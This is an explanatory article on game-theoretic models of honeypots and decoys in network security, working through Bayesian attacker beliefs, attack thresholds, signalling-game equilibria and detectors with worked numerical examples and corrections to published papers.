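# Game models of decoys and the attacker's beliefs about them

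## How decoys act on an attacker's beliefs

A decoy is anything a defender deploys to look like a real asset so that an attacker misjudges what is there. The best-known decoy in computer security is the honeypot, a computer system, usually monitored, that has no legitimate use. Any visitor other than its administrator is therefore probably an intruder.

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide, has become a common way to study decoys. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, review 24 articles that use it to model defensive deception. They use "honey-x" as a collective term for honeypots, honeynets and related decoys. They also adopt a definition in which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief or lack a true one.

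### What decoys are for

Defenders use honeypots to record how intruders work, draw effort away from real systems and raise an alarm. Ferguson-Walter (2022), a government researcher who ran a series of experiments on decoys, reports that they slowed and confused experienced red teamers (professionals who attack networks to test them) and set off alerts that revealed the red teamers' presence.

An intruder who recognises a honeypot leaves, and the defender learns little. But the defender can also benefit when an intruder mistakes a real machine for a honeypot. Rowe, Custy and Duong (2007), in *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots*, proposed making ordinary computers look like honeypots to scare attackers off. In their model, an attacker who grows suspicious compares the work left on the current machine with the work of starting again on another. Suppose scouting a machine takes one minute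 and compromising it takes thirty, a captured honeypot is worth a fifth of a captured real machine, and the attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the current machine is a honeypot. The attacker should then leave if more than about 18 minutes of work remain.

Those inputs are plausible guesses, not measurements. Rowe and his co-authors did see attacks on their own honeypot fall over time, but they offer fear of honeypots only as a possible reason. They also argue that a defender could get some of the benefit by spreading stories about fake honeypots without building any, because the stories raise the estimate on which the attacker bases the decision.

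### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The models need a rule for how that estimate moves. The attacker starts with a prior, the probability it gives to a system being a decoy before observing anything about it. It then observes something, and asks how probable the observation would be if the system were a decoy and how probable if the system were real. These two probabilities are the likelihoods. Bayes' rule combines them with the prior to give the posterior, the attacker's probability after the observation:

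posterior = (prior × likelihood if decoy) / (prior × likelihood if decoy + (1 − prior) × likelihood if real)

Suppose 20 of the 100 machines on a network are honeypots, so the attacker's prior probability that any one machine is a honeypot is 20%. The attacker looks at one machine and finds very few files, nearly all with the same old modification date. Rowe and his co-authors list both as signs of a honeypot. If 60% of honeypots and 10% of real machines look like this, then 12 honeypots and 8 real machines do, and the posterior rises to 12/20, or 60%. If the machine looks normal instead, the posterior falls to 10%, because 8 honeypots and 72 real machines look normal.

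The average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each arises, equals the prior of 20%. This equality holds for any Bayesian attacker whose prior and likelihoods are correct, so the defender cannot make such an attacker more or less suspicious on average. The defender can only influence which systems attract suspicion and how much suspicion varies between them.

### The attack threshold

A belief matters to the defender when it changes what the attacker does. Let the attacker gain G from attacking a real system and lose L from attacking a decoy, with the cost of the attack already counted in both, and let withdrawing be worth zero. If q is the posterior probability of a decoy, attacking is worth (1 − q)G − qL on average. The attacker should attack when

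(1 − q)G − qL > 0, that is, G > q(G + L), that is, q < G/(G + L).

The ratio G/(G + L) is the attack threshold. When the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 50%, so the attacker in the example would attack an unexamined machine, which it thinks is 20% likely to be a decoy, and withdraw from a suspicious one at 60%. If the loss is only half the gain, the threshold rises to two thirds and the same attacker attacks in both cases, even though the sparse files make it more suspicious.

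If withdrawing has a nonzero payoff, G is how much better attacking is than withdrawing when the system is real, and L is how much worse it is when the system is a decoy. Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, define their two constants this way and arrive at the same ratio. The threshold also explains why the defender's payoff in their results improves sharply between 40% and 41% honeypots. At the threshold, the attacker switches from attacking to withdrawing. Its own payoff hardly changes because it is indifferent between the two, but the defender does much better when it withdraws.

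Suppose the attacker can use a perfect test, which reduces its payoff by c, to attack only real systems. Its expected payoff is then (1 − q)G − c. Testing is better than attacking blind if c is below qL, and better than withdrawing if c is below (1 − q)G. The attacker will therefore accept the largest c at the threshold, where attacking blind and withdrawing have the same expected payoff.

### Why beliefs and strategies need solving together

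The example took the 60% and the 10% as given, but on a real network the defender has a lot of influence over both. A defender who learns that attackers avoid machines with few files can fill the honeypots with plausible documents, strip files from real machines, or do both. If real machines also come to show the sign 60% of the time, the sign carries no information, the posterior stays at 20%, and an attacker with a 50% threshold attacks every machine. The defender then has reason to change the machines again.

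In a game model, the likelihoods in Bayes' rule are the defender's strategy. Pawlick and Zhu use the probability that the defender gives a certain description to a certain kind of system as the likelihood. The attacker must know the defender's strategy to work out its posterior, but the defender must know how the attacker will respond to that posterior to choose a strategy. The modeller therefore looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs that are consistent with each other and in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

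*Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models a network in which each machine displays high or low "liveness", meaning how active it looks. Real machines show high liveness with a probability γ that the defender cannot change, while honeypots show it with a probability d that the defender chooses. If p is the share of honeypots, the attacker's posterior probability that a machine showing high liveness is a honeypot is pd / (pd + (1 − p)γ).

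Suppose honeypots are common on this network. If d is large, a lively machine is so likely to be a trap that the attacker leaves all lively machines alone, and the defender's extra effort to make honeypots lively is wasted. If d is small, the attacker hits every lively machine, so the defender wants all its honeypots to look lively. The only stable value of d is the one that leaves the attacker indifferent between attacking a lively machine and leaving it alone. Substituting that value into the formula gives a posterior of exactly G/(G + L), the attacker's threshold, where G and L are the gain and loss for lively machines.

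### The kinds of game

The model of Xu and colleagues is a signalling game. One player, the sender, knows something the other does not, called the sender's type. Here the type is whether a system is real or a honeypot. The sender chooses a message, which need not be true and can be a description, a level of activity or anything else the other player can see. That player, the receiver, updates its belief about the type after seeing the message, then acts.

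The usual solution for such a game is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It has three requirements:

- for each type, the sender's message is the best available given how the receiver responds;
- for each message, the receiver's action is the best available given its belief;
- the belief follows from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

If a defender describes every system as normal, the attacker never sees the description "honeypot", so Bayes' rule cannot determine what the attacker would believe on seeing it. The modeller has to specify that belief. In Pawlick and Zhu's honeypot game, it only has to fall on the side of the attack threshold that sustains the equilibrium, so the modeller can choose from many beliefs.

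In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same message, so the attacker learns nothing from it and keeps its prior belief. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different message, so the attacker can infer the type. Pawlick and Zhu prove that their honeypot game has no separating equilibrium, as one would expect when the attacker wants to hit real systems and the defender wants it to hit honeypots. In a partially separating equilibrium, as in the liveness model, the attacker learns something from the message but remains uncertain about the type.

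In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. Security models usually make the defender the leader, on the grounds that attackers scout before they strike. If the defender commits to probabilities for where decoys are placed, the attacker knows how likely each location is to hold a decoy but not which locations do.

When a defender commits to a strategy planned against a perfectly rational attacker, the attacker is again often indifferent among several targets. The standard solution assumes that the attacker then picks the one that is best for the defender. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, used simulated networks with real vulnerabilities to measure how much the defender's payoff depends on this assumption. In one game the defender's best commitment left five targets tied, and against an attacker who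 chose among them with equal probability, the defender received about half a point less utility than the standard solution predicted. In another, nine targets tied and the shortfall was roughly seventeen points. Planning instead for an attacker who usually, but not always, picks the better target raised the defender's actual payoff by 46% to 175%. Because the attackers were simulated, these results show how fragile the assumption is but not how real intruders choose.

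Some of the models are also zero-sum: one player's gain is the other's loss. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026), for example, the attacker's payoff is its probability of reaching a critical asset, and the defender's payoff is the negative of that probability. Games with honeypots are often not zero-sum. In the liveness model, the defender pays to maintain a honeypot that nobody attacks, and the attacker gains nothing from the expense.

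Zero-sum games are popular partly because they are easier to solve. To make its worst case as good as possible, the defender chooses probabilities that maximise a number v, where its average payoff must be at least v whichever action the attacker takes. Average payoffs are linear in these probabilities, so this is a linear program, the maximisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints, which computers solve efficiently. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) also uses a linear program to find the equilibrium of a game with many steps, even though the attacker's beliefs and the defender's policy depend on each other throughout.

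### Three meanings of a prior about decoys

"The attacker's prior" can mean three different things, and a result that holds for one may fail for another.

The attacker's prior can be the true share of decoys, known to both sides. Pawlick and Zhu fix the ratio of honeypots to normal systems and assign each system its type at random, so the prior equals the ratio. This is the simplest assumption and perhaps the least realistic. Rahman and colleagues call it nearly impossible for real players to share an exact model of the game.

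The attacker may also rely on a belief about the number of decoys, formed from rumour, past experience or the defender's publicity. That belief may be wrong, and the network may hold many more decoys than the attacker expects, or none. Defenders can influence the belief through publicity but seem wary of doing so. *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, an Infosecurity Magazine article on a pilot by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reports that 90% of organisations prefer not to advertise their decoys, although there is evidence that attackers who know about honeypots become less confident.

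Alternatively, the attacker may not consider decoys at all. Bayes' rule can represent this as a prior of zero, but then the posterior stays at zero whatever the attacker observes. Many theorists prefer to say that such an attacker is playing a different game in its own mind. A hypergame is a model in which the players hold different views of which game they are playing, and *Secure-by-synthesis network with active deception and temporal logic specifications* (2020) uses one for an attacker who misreads which hosts are decoys.

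The example network shows how much the distinction matters. Only the attacker's prior changes. The network still has 20 honeypots among 100 machines, the sign still appears on 60% of honeypots and 10% of real machines, and the threshold is 50%.

| Attacker's prior | Posterior with the sign | Posterior without it | Real machines attacked (of 80) | Honeypots attacked (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
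| 0% (no thought of decoys) | 0% | 0% | 80 | 20 |
| 5% (too low) | 24% | 2% | 80 | 20 |
| 20% (correct) | 60% | 10% | 72 | 8 |
| 80% (too high) | 96% | 64% | 0 | 0 |

Attackers who have never thought about decoys are best for a defender who wants to study intruders, because they never avoid honeypots. A defender who only wants to protect the real machines would rather face attackers who greatly overestimate the number of decoys. The table keeps the decoys' appearance fixed, but a defender who knew the attacker's prior would adjust it accordingly.

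Kouam and Rass make a similar distinction for hidden intrusion detectors. Their attacker knows the defence exactly, holds a probabilistic belief about it, or knows nothing and treats every deployment as equally likely. Even the attacker who knows nothing allows for the possibility of detectors, which makes it very different from one who has never thought of them.

The first cases are signalling games in which the attacker's prior belief that a system is a honeypot equals the share of honeypots, first without and then with evidence that can expose a decoy. The next is a game in which the defender chooses how decoys look. The Cyber Deception Game then compares informed and naive attackers, and hypergames cover attackers who do not know decoys exist. Partially observable stochastic games model attacks that unfold over time, and the Deceptive Resource Allocation Game has one real asset among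 several candidates. The last cases are experiments with human and language-model attackers, only some of whom are told about decoys beforehand.

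## A signalling game where the share of honeypots is the prior

Several later models of honeypots build on the signalling game in Carroll and Grosu's *A Game Theoretic Investigation of Deception in Network Security* (2011). Each system on a network is randomly either real or a honeypot, in proportions that both players know, so the share of honeypots is the attacker's prior. The defender sees which type each system is and can present it truthfully or disguise it as the other type. The attacker sees only the presentation, and then attacks, withdraws, or accepts a lower payoff to test the system before attacking.

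Pawlick and Zhu solve a smaller version without the test, because they model honeypot detection separately. They adapt their payoffs from Carroll and Grosu:

| System | Attacker attacks | Attacker withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Real | attacker 15, defender −10 | attacker 0, defender 1 |
| Honeypot | attacker −22, defender 5 | attacker 0, defender 0 |

### Why the attacker ignores the message

The game has no separating equilibrium. If the defender labelled every system truthfully, the attacker would attack the systems labelled real and leave the ones labelled honeypots alone. But then the defender could label a real system a honeypot and get 1 instead of −10, or label a honeypot real and get 5 instead of 0. Reversing the labels doesn't help, because the attacker would know they were reversed and the defender would again want to use the other label.

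The argument depends on the assumption that disguising a system does not itself reduce the defender's payoff. *Deception-Based Game Theoretical Approach to Mitigate DoS Attacks* (Çeker, Zhuang and colleagues, 2016) includes such a reduction, and separating equilibria exist for some parameter values. With the payoffs above, truthful labels would be stable if disguising a real system reduced the defender's payoff by more than 11 and disguising a honeypot reduced it by more than 5.

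When labels are free, the equilibria in which the defender doesn't randomise are pooling ones, where real systems and honeypots get the same label. The attacker then acts on its prior and either attacks everything or withdraws from everything. It makes no difference whether the shared label is "real" or "honeypot".

The attacker's belief about the unused label must lead it to take the same action as it does for the label in use. If the attacker attacks everything but would withdraw on seeing the unused label, the defender would start putting that label on real systems. If the attacker withdraws from everything but would attack on seeing the unused label, the defender would put that label on honeypots to draw attacks.

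Carroll and Grosu also find partially separating equilibria, in which the defender has a reason to reveal some of the truth.

### The threshold at 59% real systems

If r is the share of real systems, the attacker gets an average of 15r − 22(1 − r) = 37r − 22 from attacking. This is positive when r is above 22/37, or about 59%. The defender gets an average of r per system if the attacker withdraws and 5(1 − r) − 10r = 5 − 15r if it attacks.

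| Real systems | Attacker's choice | Attacker's payoff per system | Defender's payoff per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | withdraw | 0 | 0.20 |
| 50% | withdraw | 0 | 0.50 |
| 59% | withdraw | 0 | 0.59 |
| 60% | attack | 0.20 | −4.00 |
| 75% | attack | 5.75 | −6.25 |
| 90% | attack | 11.30 | −8.50 |

At the threshold, the defender's payoff falls from about 0.59 to about −3.9, while the attacker's payoff is zero on both sides. Pawlick and Zhu conclude that a defender who can choose the mix should come as close to the threshold as possible without crossing it. In one sentence they mistakenly give the target as 40% normal systems, but their own numbers give 40% honeypots and 60% normal systems. A defender who followed that sentence would still deter the attacker but would get 0.40 per system instead of 0.59.

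The advice also depends on averaging over all systems, including the honeypots. A company usually has a fixed number of real machines and adds honeypots to them. Honeypots are free in this game, but once there are enough to make the attacker withdraw, adding more changes nothing because the defender still earns 1 from each real machine. The hard part is reaching that threshold, which takes 15 honeypots for every 22 real machines, or more than 6,800 for a company with 10,000 real machines.

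If the attacker can also test systems, the defender needs even more honeypots. Carroll and Grosu's test lowers the attacker's payoff by a fixed amount, but reduces its loss if the system is a honeypot. Suppose the test lowers the payoff by 2 and reduces the loss from 22 to 4. The expected payoff from testing first is then 15r − 4(1 − r) − 2 = 19r − 6. The attacker would test when between about 32% and 89% of systems are real, attack without testing above that range, and withdraw below it. To keep the attacker away, the defender would need honeypots to make up 68% of the network instead of 41%.

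### What the jump means for an unsure defender

A defender just on the safe side of the threshold relies on the attacker to act on a tiny difference in payoff. At 59% real systems, an attacker who attacks anyway gives up 0.17 per system, while the defender loses 4.44. Pawlick and Zhu warn that a malicious attacker might accept that small loss to do the damage.

Uncertainty about the attacker's payoffs leads to the same problem. Suppose the defender thinks a real system is equally likely to be worth 10, 15 or 20 to the attacker. The thresholds are about 69%, 59% and 52% real systems. If the defender plans for the average value and chooses 59%, it gets 0.59 in two cases and −3.85 in the third, or −0.89 on average. If it chooses 52%, it deters the attacker in all three cases and gets 0.52. It should therefore plan for the highest payoff it considers plausible. Even a small doubt justifies a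 wide margin. If a network with 50% real systems is sure to deter the attacker, it is better than one with 59% whenever the chance of an attack at 59% is above 2%.

The attacker's prior may also be wrong. If 41% of systems are honeypots but the attacker believes only 30% are, it attacks everything and the defender gets −3.85. Adding honeypots won't deter this attacker unless it finds out about them.

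Rahman and colleagues smooth out the jump by planning for an attacker who makes mistakes. In their rule, the attacker chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(λU), where U is the option's payoff to the attacker and λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the best option. With λ = 1, chosen here for illustration, the attacker in Pawlick and Zhu's game attacks with a probability of 46% when 59% of systems are real, but only 3% when 50% are. The defender then does best with about 47% real systems, which earns it about 0.45 per system, compared with −1.4 at 59%.

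A plan that allows for attacker mistakes does slightly worse than the standard plan when the attacker makes none. In Rahman and colleagues' simulations, the difference was 0.12 to 0.24 points against attackers who concentrated on the single best target.

### The optimal share of honeypots

Pawlick and Zhu let the defender relabel any machine. Xu and colleagues consider this unrealistic for real machines, whose behaviour depends on the work they do. In their liveness model, the defender controls only the honeypots, including how many to add. The probability that a real machine looks lively, γ, is fixed. Each honeypot costs something to run, and the defender's payoff is the total payoff across the network divided by the number of real machines.

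Their numerical example has these payoffs:

| Machine | Attacker's payoff from attacking | Defender's payoff if the attacker attacks | Defender's payoff if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lively real machine | 30 | −40 | 0 |
| Quiet real machine | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Lively honeypot | −110 | 15 | −85 |
| Quiet honeypot | −20 | 5 | −5 |

An attacker is indifferent about attacking lively machines when there are 30/110 lively honeypots for each lively real machine. For quiet machines the ratio is 10/20. If there are 100 real machines and half look lively, the defender needs about 14 honeypots (12% of the whole network) to make lively machines unattractive and about 39 (27.9%) to make both groups unattractive. In general, the lower threshold is Aγ honeypots per real machine and the upper threshold is Aγ + B(1 − γ), where A and B are the attacker's ratios of gain to loss for lively and quiet machines.

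The equilibrium depends on where the share of honeypots falls:

- Below 12%, the defender makes every honeypot look lively and the attacker attacks everything.
- Between 12% and 27.9%, the defender makes only some honeypots look lively. The attacker attacks every quiet machine and 90% of lively ones.
- Above 27.9%, the attacker leaves quiet machines alone but still attacks 80% of lively ones.

In this game, unlike Pawlick and Zhu's, even a large number of honeypots doesn't deter the attacker completely. The defender loses 80 by making a honeypot look lively and gains 100 if the attacker hits it. If the attacker hit fewer than 80% of lively machines, the defender would stop making honeypots look lively. Every lively machine would then be real, and the attacker would attack them again.

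Xu and colleagues prove that the best share of honeypots is always next to one of the two thresholds. Up to the upper threshold, each extra honeypot earns more from attacks than it costs, except at the switch at the lower threshold. Above the upper threshold, each extra honeypot only adds to the upkeep. When γ is 0.5, they recommend 28.9% honeypots, just above the upper threshold. The defender then loses about 18 per real machine, compared with 30 if there were no honeypots.

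They also report that the lower threshold becomes the better choice once γ reaches about 0.79, but this does not follow from their own payoffs. The defender gets −20 − 175γ/11 at the lower threshold and −2.5 − 679γ/22 just above the upper one. At γ = 0.79 these are about −32.6 and −26.9, and the upper threshold remains better for every γ up to 1. The error seems to come from their general formula for the lower threshold, whose slope differs from the one they calculate for the example. When γ is 0.85, they recommend 17.8% honeypots, for a payoff of about −33.5, but slightly more than 23.5% would give about −28.7.

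The defender's payoff jumps in this model too. With γ at 0.5, it is about −26 just below the upper threshold and −18 just above it, and the recommended share is only one percentage point above that threshold. If an attack costs the attacker 9 instead of the assumed 10, the threshold rises to about 30%, so a defender with 28.9% honeypots falls below it and gets −26.

### How the attacker learns the defender's strategy

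Xu and colleagues also study how the players might reach the equilibrium. They use fictitious play, in which each player treats the other's past behaviour as a fixed strategy and chooses the best reply to it.

The defender counts how often the attacker has attacked lively and quiet machines, and chooses the next honeypot's appearance accordingly. The attacker has a harder task because it can't tell which machines are honeypots. Xu and colleagues give it the share of honeypots, p, and the probability γ that a real machine looks lively. It then counts the share S of all machines that have looked lively. If honeypots look lively with probability d, then S should be close to pd + (1 − p)γ, so the attacker estimates

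d = (S − γ)/p + γ.

For example, if 28.9% of machines are honeypots, γ is 0.5 and 46% of machines have looked lively, the attacker infers that about 36% of honeypots look lively. It puts this estimate into Bayes' rule and decides whether to attack.

To prove that fictitious play converges, Xu and colleagues rewrite the game as a table. The defender can choose a lively honeypot or a quiet one. The attacker can attack all machines, only lively ones, only quiet ones, or none. A 2005 theorem by Berger guarantees convergence in games of this shape unless certain payoffs tie. Xu and colleagues avoid ties by moving the share of honeypots slightly off the threshold and excluding one value of γ, which is 0.25 in their example. The convergence is in the frequencies of the players' actions, so the attacker can keep switching between attacking lively machines and leaving them alone.

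Berger's theorem applies to players who see each other's full choice in every round, while the attacker in the algorithm sees only whether a machine looks lively. The evidence that the algorithm converges therefore comes mainly from simulation. Xu and colleagues ran it for 100,000 rounds. With γ at 0.5, the attacker settled after about 10,000 rounds on attacking 80% of lively machines and no quiet ones. Its posterior for lively machines settled at 21%, exactly its attack threshold for them. For quiet machines the posterior was 35%, just above the threshold of 33%. With γ at 0.85, play also converged, but Xu and colleagues make another slip in describing it. They write that the attacker never attacked quiet machines, when their equilibrium requires it to attack all of them.

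Ten thousand rounds is far more than one intruder is likely to play. The result makes more sense for a large group of attackers who share what they see.

The attacker also learns only how the defender uses its honeypots, not how many there are. Suppose it believes that 15% of machines are honeypots when the true share is 28.9%. If it saw that 46% of machines look lively, it would conclude that few honeypots look lively, and so it would attack everything. It couldn't correct the mistake from the 46% alone, because many combinations of p and d produce the same share of lively machines. It would have to find out which of its past targets were honeypots.

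### Where the payoffs come from

Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, object that models like Carroll and Grosu's use arbitrary constants as payoffs, unconnected to vulnerability scores or financial losses, and keep threat probabilities fixed when they could be updated from a network's live security logs.

The complaint about payoffs is partly justified. There is no obvious reason why an attacker should lose 22 rather than 10 by attacking a honeypot, and with a loss of 10 the defender would need 60% honeypots, rather than 41%, to deter the attacker. But the threshold depends only on the ratio of the attacker's loss to its gain, so a defender doesn't have to put a dollar value on every outcome to work out how many honeypots it needs.

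Hossain and Calboreanu propose a calibration based on the 2023 attacks on two casino companies, MGM Resorts and Caesars Entertainment. They take an exploitability score of 2.87 from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard for rating security flaws, divide it by the maximum of 3.887, and treat the result, 73.9%, as the attacker's chance of success. They simulate an average annual loss of $92.58 million from estimates of MGM's losses, and set the cost of isolating the network at $15 million. With these figures, the defender should isolate the network when the probability of an attack exceeds 15/(0.739 × 92.58), or 21.9%. The defender uses live logs to update the probability of an attack by Bayes' rule. One reliable alert raises it from 2% to about 38%, which is enough to trigger isolation.

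This calibration doesn't fix Carroll and Grosu's game, because its model has no honeypots and updates the defender's belief that an attack is under way rather than the attacker's belief about decoys. The attacker's payoffs don't affect the 21.9% threshold either. The probabilities are also only partly dynamic, since the attacker's chance of success stays fixed throughout, as Hossain and Calboreanu acknowledge.

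Some of the inputs are also doubtful:

- Dividing a score by its maximum gives a number between 0 and 1, but not necessarily the frequency with which attacks succeed.
- The simulated annual loss already includes the 73.9%, so multiplying by it again counts it twice. Counting it once would lower the threshold to about 16%.
- The $15 million is an estimate of the ransom Caesars paid, not the cost of isolating MGM's network. MGM shut down its systems by hand and lost more than $100 million. If isolation cost that much, the threshold would be above 100% and the defender would never isolate anything.

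Hossain and Calboreanu put the value of a successful attack to the attacker at $15 million to $30 million and the cost of mounting one at $50,000 to $250,000. If the defender contains the attack, the attacker loses only that cost. If it also lost no more than that by attacking a honeypot, it would attack unless it was about 98% sure that the system was a honeypot, compared with 41% in Pawlick and Zhu's example. A moderate number of honeypots would deter such an attacker only if hitting one did it much more harm than a wasted attempt, for instance by exposing its methods or ending its access to the network.

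Çeker and colleagues proposed deriving payoffs from existing security evaluations. A decade later, Rahman and colleagues tied payoffs to security data more directly by building them from CVSS scores. In their example, a server with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used piece of software, is worth 10 to the attacker. Trapping an attacker there earns the defender 5 × 10 − 15 + 3 = 38, where 15 is the cost of the decoy and 3 is what the attacker spends. The 10 comes from the scores, but the other numbers are assumptions, so Rahman and colleagues varied them in 25 ways. The advantage of planning for a noisy attacker held each time.

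## Signalling games with evidence, where decoys can be detected

In the games so far, the attacker cannot check what the defender shows it, but real attackers do check. Pawlick and Zhu mention Honeypot Hunter, a program that finds the honeypots in lists of proxy servers. They also describe fuzzy benchmarking, which times instructions that run more slowly on a virtual machine (a simulated computer, which often hosts a honeypot) than on a physical one.

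They therefore add a detector to the signalling game. After the defender labels a system as normal or as a honeypot, the detector either raises an alarm or stays silent. It raises an alarm with probability β if the label is false (the true-positive rate) and α if the label is true (the false-positive rate), where α is no higher than β. Observing the detector doesn't reduce the attacker's payoff, whereas probing does in the honeypot selection game. If α equals β, alarms carry no information and the game is the same as without the detector. If β is 1 and α is 0, the attacker can always tell what a system is.

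The first paper solved the imperfect cases numerically for a few error rates. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) found the equilibria for the general case in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*. They note that the "detector" can be a tool or can stand for clues that the defender leaks by accident, such as honeypot traffic that all comes from one automated source, or simulated mouse movements that no person would make.

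### Updating twice

The attacker updates its belief first on the label and then on the evidence. Let p be the share of honeypots, and suppose the defender gives a certain label to honeypots with probability h and to real systems with probability k. After seeing the label, the attacker's probability that the system is a honeypot is

q₁ = ph / (ph + (1 − p)k).

This becomes the prior for the second step. If the detector's output (alarm or silence) has probability a for a honeypot with this label and b for a real system with this label, then

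q₂ = q₁a / (q₁a + (1 − q₁)b).

Under the label "normal", an alarm has a = β and b = α, because the label is false for honeypots. Under the label "honeypot", a = α and b = β, so an alarm suggests that the system is real.

Suppose the defender labels every system as normal, 60% of systems are real, β is 0.8 and α is 0.5. The label gives the attacker no information, so q₁ stays at 40%. An alarm raises it to 0.32/0.62, or 52%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 0.08/0.38, or 21%. With the payoffs from the previous game, the attacker attacks when its posterior is below 15/37, or 41%. It therefore attacks when there is no alarm and withdraws when there is one.

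Without a detector, the attacker attacks when more than 59% of systems are real. With a detector, the threshold depends on whether there is an alarm. After an alarm, attacking is worthwhile if 15 × 0.5r > 22 × 0.8(1 − r), where r is the share of real systems, so r must be above 70%. Without an alarm, r only has to be above 37%. Between these values, the attacker attacks only if there is no alarm. A better detector widens this range. With β at 0.9 and α at 0.3, the thresholds are 81% after an alarm and 17% without one.

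### Why pure-strategy equilibria disappear

In the game without a detector, the defender could always give every system the same label. In the middle of the range this no longer works. Take the network above, with 60% real systems all labelled normal. The attacker hits half of the real systems and a fifth of the honeypots, since those are the shares that stay silent. The question is what it would do if it saw the unused label, "honeypot":

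- If it would always attack, the defender would move honeypots to that label, and if it would always withdraw, real systems, just as in the game without a detector.
- If it would attack only after silence, real systems would again be safer with the new label, because the detector would catch 80% of them lying and the attacker would leave those alone.
- If it would attack only after an alarm, honeypots would do better with the new label. They would now be telling the truth, but the detector would raise false alarms on half of them and the attacker would hit that half instead of a fifth.

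Whatever the attacker would do, the defender wants to change some labels. The last case requires a detector that Pawlick and colleagues call aggressive, meaning that α + β is above 1. With a conservative detector, where α + β is below 1, the real systems gain by switching instead, because the detector will probably miss the lie. When α + β is exactly 1, neither type gains by switching, so both keep the same label.

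In earlier numerical work with three imperfect detectors, Pawlick and Zhu found pure-strategy equilibria when 90% or 20% of systems were real, but none when 60% were.

What remains is a partially separating equilibrium in which both players randomise. Pawlick and colleagues work out an example with 28% honeypots, β at 0.9 and α at 0.3. The defender labels 9% of real systems and 47% of honeypots as honeypots, and the rest as normal. For 1,000 systems, this gives:

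| Label | Detector | Real systems | Honeypots | Posterior for a honeypot | Attacker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | silent | 459 | 15 | 3% | attacks |
| Normal | alarm | 197 | 134 | 41% | attacks 17% of the time |
| Honeypot | alarm | 58 | 39 | 41% | attacks 83% of the time |
| Honeypot | silent | 6 | 92 | 93% | withdraws |

The attacker believes the label if there is no alarm. If there is an alarm, the attacker's posterior is exactly at the attack threshold, so it is willing to randomise, and it usually acts against the label.

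The attacker's probabilities make the defender indifferent too, because overall the attacker hits 75% of real systems and 25% of honeypots under either label. With any aggressive detector, these shares are β/(α + β) of real systems and α/(α + β) of honeypots. Pawlick and colleagues prove that an attacker who plays this way gets the same payoff however the defender labels its systems. The defender still has to randomise in the right proportions, because otherwise the attacker could switch to a better strategy.

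For this example, the general formula in the paper's main text gives 6% and 77% for the defender's probabilities, but Pawlick and colleagues report 9% and 47%. Anyone reusing the model should take these probabilities from the indifference equations in the paper's appendix. Zhang, Huang and colleagues reprint the same general formula in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (2019).

### Five regimes of the prior

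Each label has one threshold for alarms and one for silence, which makes four thresholds and five regimes. The shares below are of real systems, for the two detectors used so far:

| Regime | β = 0.8, α = 0.5 | β = 0.9, α = 0.3 | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production-dominant | above 79% | above 91% | one label for all, either one | attacks everything |
| Production-heavy | 70–79% | 81–91% | labels all as normal | attacks everything |
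| Middle | 48–70% | 33–81% | mixes labels | uses label and evidence |
| Honeypot-heavy | 37–48% | 17–33% | labels all as honeypots | withdraws from everything |
| Honeypot-dominant | below 37% | below 17% | one label for all, either one | withdraws from everything |

In the two "heavy" regimes, the defender has to label everything as the more common type. Pawlick and Zhu (2017), in *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security*, describe this as evidence forcing the defender to be truthful about the majority. With a conservative detector, the defender instead labels everything as the rarer type.

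The middle regime stops at 48% rather than 37% because of the honeypot-heavy regime. When 40% of systems are real, for example, and the defender labels every system as normal, the attacker attacks those that raise no alarm. If the defender instead labels every system as a honeypot, an alarm suggests that a system is real, but real systems are so rare that the attacker still doesn't attack.

The defender needs to reach this regime to deter the attacker completely. Against an attacker with no detector, complete deterrence requires 15 honeypots for every 22 real machines, or about 6,800 for a company with 10,000 real machines. An aggressive detector multiplies that number by β/α, so the same company would need about 10,900 honeypots against the weaker detector and 20,500 against the better one.

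### How a defender can gain from being detectable

One would expect the attacker's detector to hurt the defender. Often it does, but not always:

| Real systems | Defender's payoff, no detector | β = 0.8, α = 0.5 | β = 0.9, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 | −2.15 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.92 | −3.00 |
| 60% | −4.00 | −2.69 | −3.85 |
| 70% | −5.50 | −3.46 | −4.70 |
| 80% | −7.00 | −7.00 | −5.55 |
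| 90% | −8.50 | −8.50 | −8.50 |

When half the systems are real, honeypots alone would have kept the attacker away. The weaker detector makes the attacker confident enough to attack some systems, and the defender's payoff falls from 0.5 to about −2, while the attacker gains only about 0.4.

Between roughly 60% and 70%, the defender benefits when the attacker has the same detector. Without it, the attacker would attack every system in this range, but with it the attacker spares some real ones. Pawlick and colleagues call the attacker without good evidence "reckless", and the defender loses far more from its attacks on real systems than it gains from its attacks on honeypots.

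Suppose 65 of 100 systems are real. With the weaker detector, the attacker spares 25 real systems it would otherwise have hit, each worth 11 to the defender. It also avoids about 21.5 honeypots, each of which would have earned the defender 5. The defender's net gain is about 167, or 1.67 per system. The attacker also gains, because it wastes fewer attacks on honeypots.

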